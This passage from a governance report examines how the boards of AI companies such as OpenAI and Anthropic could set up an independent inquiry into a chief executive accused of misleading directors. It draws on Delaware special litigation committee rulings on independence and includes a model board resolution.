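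The directors can then meet without the executive and pass a resolution setting up the inquiry. An accused executive who is also a director should not attend, vote or receive the papers. At AI companies with unusual structures, it may be unclear which directors should take part.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and now has one board for the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and another for its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists commitments OpenAI made so that the state would not object to the restructuring. Under these commitments, only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them.

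The company's board is the natural body to investigate its own chief executive, since it can direct the staff and search the company's systems. The Foundation's board can still investigate what its own members were told and whether the company's directors are doing their job. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree about what is reasonable. The clause does not mention investigations, but an inquiry into whether the Foundation received accurate safety information seems to qualify.

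But the two boards consist largely of the same people. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 review by critics of the company, counted eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both. If the company's board refused to investigate, an appeal to the Foundation would therefore go mostly to the same directors. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain, argued that if directors who serve on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire company directors is "effectively meaningless".

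The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. The attorneys general wanted some of the Foundation's directors not to sit on the company's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to have at least two such directors.

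Kolter can observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information its directors regularly get and anything else they are given on safety. So he could notice if executives told the two boards different things, but not if they told both the same false thing. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join the safety committee and be a non-voting observer on the company's board, but the memorandum grants those information rights only to the committee's chair.

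Kolter and Christiano have two votes out of eleven, so they cannot set up a board inquiry on their own. They are obvious candidates to run one if they pass the usual independence tests. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and would have to disclose any remaining ties. Kolter might also be a witness, because he has heard what executives told the company's board.

Their committee could conduct a narrower inquiry. The committee oversees how OpenAI tests and releases models, and it can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and had met no resistance. If someone alleged that an executive had misreported a safety test, the committee could ask for the test data and halt the release until it had an answer. An allegation about an undisclosed investment would probably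 fall outside its authority.

It is less clear who would do the work. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and called on OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board had its own lawyers. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, an operating company, signed the 2025 memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, which gives some reason to doubt that the board did. A Foundation inquiry into Altman would need outside lawyers independent of his legal department.

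The simplest solution is for both boards to pass matching resolutions that create one committee with access to both organizations' records. Witnesses would then give their account only once, and neither board could avoid the issue by treating it as the other's responsibility. The directors would still face some pressure from investors. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months, although only the Foundation can choose their replacements.

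### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic, whose shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, has one board and no nonprofit parent. Its check on the board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five financially disinterested members. The Trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the share sale.

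The board has seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them. Shareholders elect the other three, but a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of that vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders can therefore choose those three directors without any other shareholder's support.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they learned of a credible complaint about the chief executive, they could urge their chosen directors to investigate, and could replace any who refused. This is an advantage over OpenAI's structure, because the trustees are separate from the board whose inaction they would be judging.

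The Trust has weaknesses of its own. The founders helped choose the first trustees, trustees choose their successors, and one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who called relying on these five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders could overrule the Trust if employees joined them. That possibility deserves attention because OpenAI's employees quickly rallied to Altman in 2023.

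Anthropic's president and board chair, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Trust's control exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating and governance committee, and the company has used the exemption to put her on that committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A complaint about either sibling should therefore bypass her and the committee. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, would be a better recipient.

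A chief executive who can break ties could defeat a proposal to investigate him if the board split evenly. In October 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that the chief executive had this power and that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including both Amodeis. Anthropic has since adopted a new charter, but other boards should check whether they have a similar combination. A board resolution cannot override the charter, so the accused chief executive would have to agree not to vote, or the Trust would have to fill the empty seat first.

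### When the directors refuse to investigate

Under Delaware law, even a single director who loses the vote may inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role, and the Court of Chancery can enforce that right. The director could use it to compare what the chief executive told the board with the underlying documents, but not to make employees sit for interviews.

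Shareholders have a slower route. If they can show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, they can ask to inspect certain company records, although Delaware narrowed this right in 2025 to mostly formal board materials. They can also bring a derivative suit, which may lead the board to form an SLC. Anthropic's public shareholders have these rights even though the founders can outvote them.

Nobody has equivalent rights over OpenAI's nonprofit parent. OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) established it as a non-stock corporation, so it has no shareholders to sue on its behalf. The people it exists to benefit can't sue on its behalf either. They are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice put it, so anyone in the world could otherwise sue over any decision they disliked. Delaware law instead makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries.

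Under one of the California statutes the memorandum cites, the state's attorney general can require people to give information under oath and produce documents, so the attorney general can investigate even if OpenAI's directors do nothing. This is not a general power to order a board to hire a law firm and investigate its chief executive, but directors would find it hard to ignore an official letter asking what they had done about a complaint.

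Under the memorandum, the attorney general's office can regularly ask questions, because members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet it twice a year and senior people from the company every quarter. The California Attorney General also reserved all rights and decided not to object on the condition that the information OpenAI had provided was accurate. If an executive had misled the directors about a fact that OpenAI then passed on to the state, the state would have been misled too.

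Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission. That is an advocacy group's interpretation, and undermining the mission is a more serious charge than a lack of candor. An attorney general would be more likely to act if an executive had misled the board about safety or the use of charitable assets than if the dispute concerned who said what about a colleague.

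Other authorities may uncover relevant evidence while investigating something else. *OpenAI Report Card* lists a House Oversight Committee investigation, a letter from ten state attorneys general asking the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings, and demands from the Federal Trade Commission for documents about safety incidents. A board could learn from these inquiries, but it should not wait for them before examining its own relationship with its chief executive.

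### What the investigators should ask

The board's resolution, or mandate, largely determines what an inquiry can find. If the board asks whether the dismissal was justified, lawyers could answer yes without deciding whether the executive had said anything false, because Delaware directors have such wide discretion. They could also conclude that dismissal was permissible but unnecessary. The published result of the WilmerHale review is close to this, although OpenAI may have asked the lawyers a broader question than the published summary covers.

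A more useful question is which statements to the board were false, and whether the speaker knew they were false. To answer it, the investigators have to go through the allegations one at a time. The board can use the answers whatever it decides about the executive's job, and the executive has specific allegations to respond to.

This approach takes longer and costs more. Without limits, it can also become unfair, because colleagues may try to add unrelated grievances, and nobody can prepare a defense against a general review of their character. The best compromise is to start with specific allegations and let the committee add related ones if it records its reasons. Complaints about management style should stay out unless they bear on what information reached the board. The investigators should also look for evidence in the executive's favor, including signs that directors already knew what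 he supposedly concealed.

Specific findings are also easier for outsiders to test. Before the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, but barred defense witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. Judge Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that discussing the scope or nature of the review would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". The order applied to one trial and was not a criticism of WilmerHale's work, but it shows that a company cannot count on being able to cite an "independent investigation" to support its case at trial.

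### A model resolution

A company with one board could adapt the following text:

1. **Committee.** The Board appoints [names] as a special committee. No member is an employee or a subject of the complaint. [The executive] will not attend its meetings, vote on its work or receive its papers.
2. **Scope.** The Committee will determine whether, between [date] and [date], the executive told the Board or any director something materially false or misleading, or withheld information that a reasonable director would have considered important. In each case, it will determine what the executive knew and whether they later corrected the record. It will start with the allegations in Schedule A and may add related ones if it records its reasons.
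3. **Powers.** The Committee may hire its own lawyers and experts, inspect any company record or system, and direct employees to cooperate. It may restrict the executive's duties or place them on paid leave. No officer may limit its access, and nobody may retaliate against a person who helps it.
4. **Budget.** The Company will pay the Committee's costs up to $[amount] without management approval. Only the independent directors may refuse a request for more.
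5. **Deadline.** The Committee will deliver an interim report within 30 days and its findings within 90 days. It may extend the second deadline once, by up to 60 days, if it gives the independent directors written reasons.
6. **Reporting.** The Committee will report only to the independent directors. It will give the executive a fair opportunity to respond before it reaches its findings, and will identify any allegation it could not resolve. The independent directors will decide what action to take and what to publish.

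Ninety days is about as long as the WilmerHale review took. A deadline protects the executive from indefinite suspicion, but the committee must be able to extend it, or an uncooperative executive could stall until it passed. The budget clause prevents management from ending the inquiry by refusing to pay for it.

At OpenAI, both boards would need to adopt the text, and the committee would report to the independent directors of each. Kolter and Christiano should receive the findings even if they are not on the committee, because the Foundation has to judge the company's directors as well as its chief executive. At Anthropic, the directors could agree to tell the trustees when an inquiry begins and what it finds, because the trustees need this information to make good use of their power to replace directors.

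### Leave, restricted duties or continued service

Keeping a chief executive in place, as OpenAI did during the WilmerHale review, avoids disruption and avoids appearing to prejudge the case, which matters if the complaint proves wrong. But witnesses must then give evidence about someone who still controls their pay and promotion. Some will stay silent, and the board may never learn what they would have said.

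Paid leave removes much of that control, and boards can impose it. TechCrunch reported in 2026, citing an internal message, that the board of Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, had put its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, on leave against his will. But employees and investors may treat leave as a finding of guilt, however carefully the board words its announcement. Leave may also give the executive a right to resign with severance, so the lawyers should read the employment contract first. A listed company also has to consider what it must tell investors.

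A board that puts an executive on leave also needs a substitute, and the obvious candidate may be a witness. The 2023 board chose Murati as interim chief executive after she had supplied most of the screenshots against Altman. A board should choose someone whose account is not in dispute, even if that person knows the business less well.

Restricting the executive's duties is usually the best starting point. The executive keeps running the business but has no say over the pay, promotion or dismissal of likely witnesses. The executive also does not discuss the allegations with these witnesses and has no contact with the investigators except through the committee. Another officer can check the executive's reports to the board against the underlying records.

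The restrictions on the executive should match the allegation. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. If the chief executive were accused of making false statements about safety tests, the board could require the alternative to make that decision until the inquiry ended. The safety committee could still intervene.

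Restrictions work only if the executive follows them. The committee should impose leave if it finds that the executive has pressured a witness or deleted a message. It should also impose leave at the outset if the allegation is well documented and the executive could cause serious harm before the inquiry ends. Dismissal need not be immediate in either case.

### How long to keep the inquiry secret

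Sutskever had a plausible reason for keeping his memo from Altman. A chief executive who learns of a complaint early can find out who made it, remind colleagues what they owe him, and rally investors before the board has established any facts. But the 2023 board kept its deliberations secret until it had decided, which left it no time to win the support it needed.

A board can keep the complaint secret for the few days it takes to secure the evidence and hire lawyers. Before interviews begin, it should tell the executive that an inquiry exists, what it concerns in general terms, and which contacts are off limits. Interviews are hard to keep secret, and an executive who hears about them from a colleague has no instructions to follow. The board can withhold the detailed allegations until the main witnesses have given their accounts, but it must share them in time for the executive to respond.

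Delaware law gives some support to this approach. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Laster explained that a board can keep a committee's legal advice from a director on the other side of a dispute if it formed the committee openly, with that director's knowledge. A group of directors that meets in secret has a weaker claim to withhold such advice. The independent directors also owe candor to their fellow directors, including the one they are investigating, so they should not give a false reason for a meeting.

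*Klaassen v. Allegro Development* (2014) shows the limits of that duty. The outside directors of Allegro, a software company, decided in advance to replace its founder and chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, and told him at a regular board meeting. He sued, arguing that they had deceived him into attending. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are not generally entitled to advance notice of what a regular meeting will discuss. It added that a court can set aside a decision the board reached by deceiving a director, but that Klaassen could no longer challenge his removal because he had gone along with it for months. A special meeting usually does require notice, and a board can act in writing without a meeting only if every director agrees. The board can therefore seldom leave the accused director out entirely.

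If the committee's findings point toward dismissal, the board should also prepare the interim chief executive, brief the senior team and contact its main investors or partners shortly before the announcement. It does not need their permission, but it should find out whether the company can function the next morning and give them its reasons before the executive gives his or hers. The briefings may leak, so the board should complete them within hours rather than weeks.

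When the board cannot wait, it can impose leave immediately and explain that an inquiry has begun. It might have good evidence, for example, that the executive is destroying records or is about to sign an agreement on false pretenses. Employees may still object, but the board can reinstate an executive on leave far more easily than one it has publicly dismissed for dishonesty.

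## Who may investigate: tests of independence from special litigation committee cases

A board committee investigating the chief executive needs directors whom other people will believe. Since 1981, Delaware judges have decided when directors can credibly judge their colleagues, mostly in disputes over special litigation committees (SLCs). Shareholders in those disputes can question committee members under oath, so the rulings describe friendships, investments and favors between directors in unusual detail.

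### Why companies form these committees

A company's board normally decides whether to pursue the company's legal claims. In *Kevin Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners, L.L.C* (Seitz, 2022), a case about the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco, Delaware's chief justice compared a lawsuit to a factory or a fleet of trucks, because it is a company asset that directors have to manage. But when the claim is against the directors themselves, and at least half of the directors have too much at stake or are too close to someone who does, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit without asking the board first.

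That leaves a single shareholder in charge of a claim that belongs to the whole company. The claim may be weak or may cost more to litigate than it could recover. Even a conflicted board can take back control by forming an SLC and giving its full authority over the case to one or more directors without such conflicts.

Courts had long allowed boards to drop claims against outsiders. In *Gall v. Exxon* in 1976, a federal court in New York let a committee of uninvolved directors drop claims against fellow directors. This broke with earlier practice, according to *Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review*, a case note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*. The obvious objection is that directors have reasons to protect one another, and that the accused often help choose who will judge them.

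### The *Zapata* test

The leading Delaware case is *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado*, decided by the state's Supreme Court in 1981. In 1975 William Maldonado, a shareholder, sued ten of Zapata's officers and directors. He alleged that the directors had brought forward the date for exercising their stock options to cut their own taxes, which cost the company a tax deduction of about the same size. By June 1979 four of the defendants had left the board. The remaining directors appointed two new outside directors and made them the only members of an "Independent Investigation Committee", whose decision would bind the company.

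That September the committee concluded that the company should end Maldonado's suits. It thought the claims had little merit and also cited legal costs, bad publicity, lost management time and employee morale. A federal judge in New York accepted the decision as a business judgment, but the Court of Chancery held that the committee had no power to end the case.

The Delaware Supreme Court took a position between the two. It held that even a board with conflicts can give independent directors its power over a lawsuit, but that judges should not simply defer to them, because directors who judge fellow directors may be biased without realizing it. A judge therefore reviews the committee's request in two steps.

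In the first step, the committee must prove that its members were independent, that they acted in good faith, and that a reasonable investigation gave them reasonable grounds for their conclusions. The judge presumes nothing in the committee's favor, and a shareholder doesn't have to prove that a member was biased. The standard is close to the one for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, so the judge must refuse the committee's request if the evidence leaves a genuine factual dispute about a member's independence.

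A committee that passes the first step may still lose at the second, where the judge can decide independently whether ending the suit would serve the company. In the El Pollo Loco case, the trial judge asked whether an independent decision maker could reasonably accept the committee's recommendation. The *Washington University* note approved of the closer scrutiny but said the second step might go too far, since courts rarely substitute their own business judgment for a board's. It suggested that shifting the burden of proof to the board might be enough.

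### States that defer more to the committee

New York's highest court had given committees more freedom two years earlier, in *Auerbach v Bennett* (Jones, 1979). General Telephone & Electronics had asked its audit committee to investigate questionable payments worldwide. The committee hired Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, a predecessor of WilmerHale that had never acted for the company, and reported bribes and kickbacks of perhaps more than $11 million. Some directors had been personally involved. When shareholders sued, the board formed an SLC of three directors who had all joined after the payments, and the SLC decided that the suit should end.

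Jones held that a court could examine whether the committee's members were independent and had investigated properly, but not whether their conclusion was wise. A judge could intervene only if the investigation was so narrow or halfhearted that it amounted to a sham. He also rejected the argument that a board with accused members cannot appoint a committee. He reasoned that only the board could order employees to cooperate, and that handing the decision to complete outsiders would usually breach the directors' duties.

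Chief Judge Cooke dissented because the shareholder had lost for lack of evidence against the committee, when the committee and the defendants held all the evidence and did not have to hand it over before the ruling. He called this a "Catch-22". Employees of an AI company are in much the same position when directors announce that an independent committee has cleared the chief executive.

Most courts have followed *Zapata*, though Nevada's Supreme Court chose the New York approach in 2017, according to Financier Worldwide's *Special litigation committees* (2026), a survey by three lawyers at Steptoe. Some states presume that a committee is independent. In *Velox Express v. Waltz* (2026), an Indiana appeals court held that the shareholder has to prove otherwise. The plaintiff had complained that two committee members were "longtime friends", which the court found insufficient.

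These differences affect how easily a company can end a lawsuit, but a friend of the accused is equally partial under any of the tests. A board that wants outsiders to trust its findings should therefore use the stricter Delaware test, wherever the company is incorporated.

### How judges weigh personal ties

Two Stanford professors made up the committee in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003). Shareholders had accused several directors of Oracle, the software company, of selling stock shortly before it announced that it had missed its growth forecasts. The professors cleared the directors in a report that mentioned only a few of the directors' ties to Stanford. The shareholders found many more in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and testimony.

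One of the accused was also a Stanford professor and had taught a committee member as a doctoral student. A second had given the university nearly $16 million, personally and through his foundation. A third, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had been discussing a $170 million scholarship program there. Neither committee member risked losing money or a job, since both had tenure and neither raised funds for Stanford. The judge, Leo Strine, still refused to end the suit. He thought professors would be troubled by accusing a colleague or a generous donor of insider trading.

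Members of the El Pollo Loco committee also had social ties to the accused, but the committee passed the independence test. The chain's controlling investor and three executives had sold about $130 million of stock days after telling analysts that recent price increases had not caused weak sales. The investor's representatives on the board included Dean Kehler, who had recruited two of the committee's three members, William Floyd and Carol Lynton, as directors.

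Floyd knew Kehler from a 30-member university board that met a few times a year. While recruiting Floyd, Kehler said the sellers had done nothing illegal or unethical, though the "optics" were poor. Lynton went to college with Kehler's wife, worked briefly with Kehler in the 1980s, and had dined with the couple about twenty times since.

Seitz wrote that directors inevitably have friends and business contacts, so the test is whether a member would rather risk her reputation than the relationship. He thought Floyd and Lynton would protect their reputations. Both had joined the board after the stock sales and faced no liability for them. Neither had a business relationship with the company, and both had disclosed their ties to Kehler at the start. Nobody disputed the third member's independence, and the committee's lawyers had never worked for the chain. One justice dissented because he thought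 members of such committees must be "above reproach".

The most recent of the major rulings is *Adam Grabski ex rel. Coinbase Global, Inc., v. Marc Andreessen, et al* (McCormick, 2026), decided in January by the head of the Court of Chancery. Directors and officers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had sold about $2.9 billion of stock when it went public in 2021, a month before it announced disappointing results. A two-person SLC found no wrongdoing. The shareholder who sued accepted that one member, Kelly Kramer, was independent, but challenged the other, Gokul Rajaram, because of his ties to Marc Andreessen. Andreessen was a Coinbase director, and his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had sold $118.7 million of the stock.

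Those ties went back to 2007, when Andreessen invested in Rajaram's start-up and joined its advisory board. Facebook bought the start-up in 2010, while Andreessen was a Facebook director, and Rajaram's share was nearly half of his net worth at the time. From 2019 he invested alongside Andreessen Horowitz at least 50 times, and Andreessen put $850,000 into Rajaram's fund. During the SLC's investigation, Rajaram exchanged hundreds of emails with the firm's staff, who called him "our MVP!!!!", and he asked one of them to keep him in mind for future deals.

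Rajaram testified that he would sue the defendants without hesitation if the investigation required it. The committee pointed out that he was worth about $400 million and that his investments alongside the firm were perhaps $2 million to $4 million of that. McCormick did not question his good faith, but she held that the ties together created an unacceptable risk of bias. Because the committee had only two members, doubt about one was enough to defeat the request.

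McCormick also limited one of Strine's better-known remarks. He had written that it "seems a stretch" to think anyone in Palo Alto could accuse Ellison of insider trading without fearing social awkwardness. She explained that neither this fear nor living in a place where the accused is powerful disqualifies a director. Otherwise, hardly anyone in Silicon Valley could investigate a prominent chief executive.

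Lynton and Floyd disclosed their ties early, and neither had built a career or a fortune with Kehler's help. Those facts seem to have mattered more than the size of any financial tie, which does not explain these results. The Stanford professors failed the test with no money at stake, and Lynton passed despite decades of friendship. Rajaram's relationship with Andreessen had helped make him rich, and he was still seeking business from it while he investigated.

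A committee that fails the independence test may still have reached the right answer. The Oracle defendants later won without a trial, on reasoning much like the professors', and McCormick thought the Coinbase defendants might too. But the Coinbase committee's ten months of work could not end the suit, because one of its two members had too many ties to an accused director.

### Earlier involvement and committees of one

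Directors who were already on the board during the disputed events may be defending their own decisions. Delaware courts tolerate more of this than an outsider might expect. In *In re Carvana Co. Stockholders Litigation* (McCormick, 2024), shareholders claimed that the family controlling Carvana, an online used-car seller, had bought company stock too cheaply early in the pandemic. Both members of the SLC had voted for the stock offering. One also ran car dealerships that had taken part in a Carvana pilot program and rented storage space from the family.

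McCormick found both members independent and ended the suit. Under Delaware law, approving a transaction does not by itself prevent a director from judging it later, and the business ties looked minor. She distinguished the case from *London v. Tyrrell* (2010), in which committee members had already dealt with the disputed valuations on an audit committee and later said they had "attacked" the shareholders' claims. Directors who know about a dispute in advance may still investigate it, as long as they do not set out to prove one side right.

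This reasoning helps less when the allegation is a lack of candor. A director who approved a stock sale can explain the decision from the record, but one who relied on an executive's allegedly false statement is a witness to what the executive said and whether it mattered. A committee should not have to assess its own member's testimony.

A committee can consist of one person, but that person has no colleague to make up for their weaknesses. A Delaware judge wrote in 1985 that a sole member should be, like Caesar's wife, above reproach. Will (2023), in *In re Baker Hughes, a GE Company, Derivative Litigation*, nevertheless accepted a one-person committee at an oilfield services company. Financier Worldwide reports that the sole member had exchanged messages with someone he was investigating, and that his report did not discuss some conflicts of interest of advisers on the disputed deal. Will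 acknowledged these flaws but found him independent and his work thorough enough.

A committee of three is safer if the board has enough candidates. Its independence then does not depend on one person's relationships, and it can replace a member who discovers a conflict during the investigation. At least one member should have no connection to the executive beyond the board itself. The El Pollo Loco committee had such a member.

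### Delaware's 2025 law on director independence

In 2025 Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which made it harder to challenge a director's independence. If the board of a company with exchange-listed stock has determined that a director meets the exchange's independence standards, courts presume that the director is independent with respect to any transaction to which the director is not a party. *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* explains that a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship to overcome the presumption. The Delaware Supreme Court has upheld the law as constitutional, according to a March 2026 report by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton.

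Will first applied the presumption in June 2026, in *Ayers v. Foley*, a dispute over directors' pay and a $50 million stock grant to a financial company's founder and chairman. She rejected challenges to three of five directors. Price Benowitz's *A New Corporate Conflict-of-Interest Law Gets Its First Court Test* reports that the plaintiff's evidence included business ties to the founder and joint investments in professional sports teams. The law firm Reed Smith concluded that plaintiffs can no longer rely on many loosely connected ties, because each fact must be material. In the Coinbase case, by contrast, McCormick had relied on the combined effect of many ties.

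The two rulings concern different stages of a lawsuit. The *Ayers* plaintiff was trying to show that the board could not fairly consider the claims, and directors at that stage were already presumed independent. An SLC that asks a court to end a suit must prove its own independence, as JD Supra's *Delaware Ruling Provides Guidance in Derivative Litigation, Underscores Texas Procedural Differences* points out. *Ayers* did not decide whether an SLC member could use the new presumption to help meet that burden.

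A board investigating its chief executive should not rely much on the legal presumption that a director is independent. Exchange standards look mainly at a director's ties to the company, such as recent employment or large payments. A director without such ties may still have become wealthy through the chief executive. The presumption also starts with the board's own determination, which will do little to persuade people who already doubt the board.

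### The independence of the law firm

Lawyers usually do most of an SLC's work. In one Delaware case, the lawyers spent more than 4,000 hours and the members about 100. Courts accept this if the members stay involved, but McCormick held in the Coinbase case that the lawyers must then meet the same standard of independence as the committee.

The Coinbase committee interviewed seven firms and chose Wilson Sonsini, a longtime Silicon Valley firm. Wilson Sonsini had represented Netscape, the browser company Andreessen co-founded, in its 1995 share sale, and had later defended Andreessen personally in several lawsuits. When it took the job, it told the committee it was advising Andreessen Horowitz on general fund matters. It estimated that this and its other open work for the defendants' businesses would bring in about $800,000, and said the work would not affect its independence.

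During the investigation, the firm represented Andreessen Horowitz in at least ten financing rounds that raised more than $700 million. It used separate teams, and nobody told the lawyers advising the SLC about these deals. The lead lawyer was a former Court of Chancery judge whose personal independence the shareholder did not question. McCormick did not need to rule on the firm's independence, but she described the arrangement as "suboptimal".

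A law firm's past work is probably the least troubling kind of tie, especially if the lawyers who did it have since left. Current work for the executive, or for a fund or company the executive controls, is harder to excuse, because the firm could lose the client if it reaches a conclusion the executive dislikes. The hope of future work is harder to detect, and years of work for a fast-growing AI developer would pay much more than a single inquiry.

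Who chose the lawyers matters less to judges than critics often assume. Carvana's general counsel gave the committee the names of two firms, including Wilson Sonsini, but said it could hire anyone it liked. The committee picked Wilson Sonsini. McCormick called it "a bad argument" that the general counsel's role alone showed a lack of independence. But a judge could examine that committee's work in detail. If employees hear only that the general counsel, who reports to the accused executive, proposed the investigators, they will reasonably be suspicious.

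The committee should draw up its own list of firms. It should ask each candidate about work for the executive, the executive's other businesses and the company's main investors, and require the chosen firm to report any such work it takes on later. The firm could also agree not to work for the company or the executive for two years after the investigation. Some good firms will decline these terms, but the terms let the company publish a simple statement about its investigators that critics can check.

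### Why the standard fits an internal inquiry imperfectly

None of these rulings binds a board investigating an employee. An SLC must meet the *Zapata* test because it asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit that a shareholder has properly brought. Directors deciding whether to keep a chief executive don't need a court's permission, and the business judgment rule normally protects their choice. They could appoint an old friend of the executive to the committee without breaking any rule in these cases.

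The rulings are still useful because they show what a skeptical outsider would need to know before believing the result. An internal inquiry arguably needs a stricter standard than an SLC, because when an SLC fails, the lawsuit continues and a court may still establish the facts, whereas there may be no second examination if an internal committee goes easy on an executive. Outsiders would also struggle to discover the problem. Shareholders learned of the Coinbase emails and many of the Oracle ties only through discovery, which an AI company's employees and the public don't have.

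Committee members should disclose their ties in writing before they start, including shared investments, jobs and introductions, donations, social contact, and who recruited them to the board. The company can publish a summary of these disclosures without revealing anything about the allegations.

Hostility can bias an investigator too. SLC cases are mostly about directors who might be too lenient, but an executive accused of lying also deserves protection from being investigated by a rival. Helen Toner could not credibly have investigated Altman in 2023, because he had discussed with Sutskever whether she should leave the board, but she was still an important witness.

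A small board may have nobody who passes all these tests, especially in an industry whose leading figures have often worked together or invested in each other's companies. It can appoint new directors, as Zapata and General Telephone did. They will need time to learn the business, and the accused executive should have no part in choosing them.

### A director who invests with the chief executive

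Suppose the chief executive of an AI company is accused of misreporting a safety test, and the board is considering a director, Ruiz, for a two-person committee. She runs a small venture fund. Over four years it has invested in eight start-ups alongside the chief executive, who introduced her to five of them. The fund's stakes are worth $2 million, and her net worth is $80 million. She joined the board after the disputed test and says she would vote to dismiss the chief executive if the facts required it.

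Ruiz has some good arguments that she is independent. Like Floyd and Lynton, she had no part in the disputed events, and she has disclosed her investments. Her eight deals are far fewer than Rajaram's fifty. In *Ayers*, joint investments in sports teams did not overcome the presumption that a director was independent.

But comparing the $2 million with her total wealth is a weak argument, because it failed for Rajaram, whose investments were an even smaller share of his wealth. The introductions matter more than the current stakes. If Ruiz finds that the chief executive lied, she will probably stop hearing about his deals, and other founders may hesitate to include her in theirs. Her promise to be tough adds little, since Rajaram made a similar promise under oath.

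A judge applying *Zapata* could decide either way, but a board has no reason to take that risk if it can appoint someone else. Suspending the joint investments during the inquiry would not solve the problem, because she could expect them to resume if she cleared him. The answer would be easier if she had made one small investment years ago, without his help, and disclosed it. It would also be easy if he had financed the company that made her rich, since her position would then be much like Rajaram's. If the board wants her technical knowledge, the committee can interview her or hire an expert.

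### OpenAI's 2024 committee

Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers made up the committee that oversaw the WilmerHale review. It was not an SLC, and no court has ruled on its independence. Under the factors Seitz used, the two men look fairly independent. They joined the board after the dismissal and faced no liability for it. They were outside directors with long careers and reputations to protect, and they interviewed several law firms before choosing one.

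Altman's influence over the appointment of Taylor and Summers is a weaker objection to their independence than it first appears. Kehler had recruited both Floyd and Lynton and had told Floyd that the stock sales were proper, yet both passed the independence test. In *Zapata*, the board that appointed the committee still included accused directors. Taylor and Summers also had the agreement of the former directors who had accused Altman, and most committees don't have their accusers' agreement.

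A more serious concern is that both men joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. If they had found that he had repeatedly misled the board, they would have had to conclude that the same deal had returned an untrustworthy chief executive to office, and they might have reopened a crisis that had nearly emptied the company. This gave them a reason to prefer clearing him, whether or not they had financial ties to him. Their position differs from the prejudgment in *London* because there is no public evidence that they set out to clear him.

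They also oversaw the company while Altman was running it. In May 2024, they said they had been in nearly daily contact with OpenAI for six months. A board of three could hardly have avoided this, but it is harder to judge a man's honesty impartially while relying on him to run the company. A third committee member with no other role at OpenAI, acceptable to Toner and McCauley, would have reduced the problem.

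The public also lacks the information that a court would demand. OpenAI's summary of the review did not include the two men's past dealings with Altman or how anyone had checked them. Taylor, for example, had co-founded an AI start-up called Sierra in 2023, and an outsider would want to know how much its business depended on OpenAI. The committee chose WilmerHale, which counts in favor of the firm's independence, but the summary omitted whether the firm had worked for OpenAI, Altman or Microsoft, and whether it had agreed to refuse later work.

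On the public evidence, Taylor and Summers resemble the El Pollo Loco committee more than Rajaram, because nobody has shown that either man owed Altman money or his career. But under *Zapata* the committee would have to prove its independence, and OpenAI has not published enough to do that. A page listing the ties that the two directors and the law firm had to Altman and the company would have let outsiders judge their independence.

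## Gathering evidence and testing whether an executive misled the board

Independent investigators can still be wrong. The lawyers who questioned McDonald's chief executive in 2019 accepted his denial without searching his email, and no test of their independence would have caught that mistake. Such mistakes are easy to make when investigating complaints about candor because these complaints are often judgments of character. For example, investigators must break Sutskever's charge of a pattern of lying into particular statements before anyone can check it.

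### From a complaint to a list of statements

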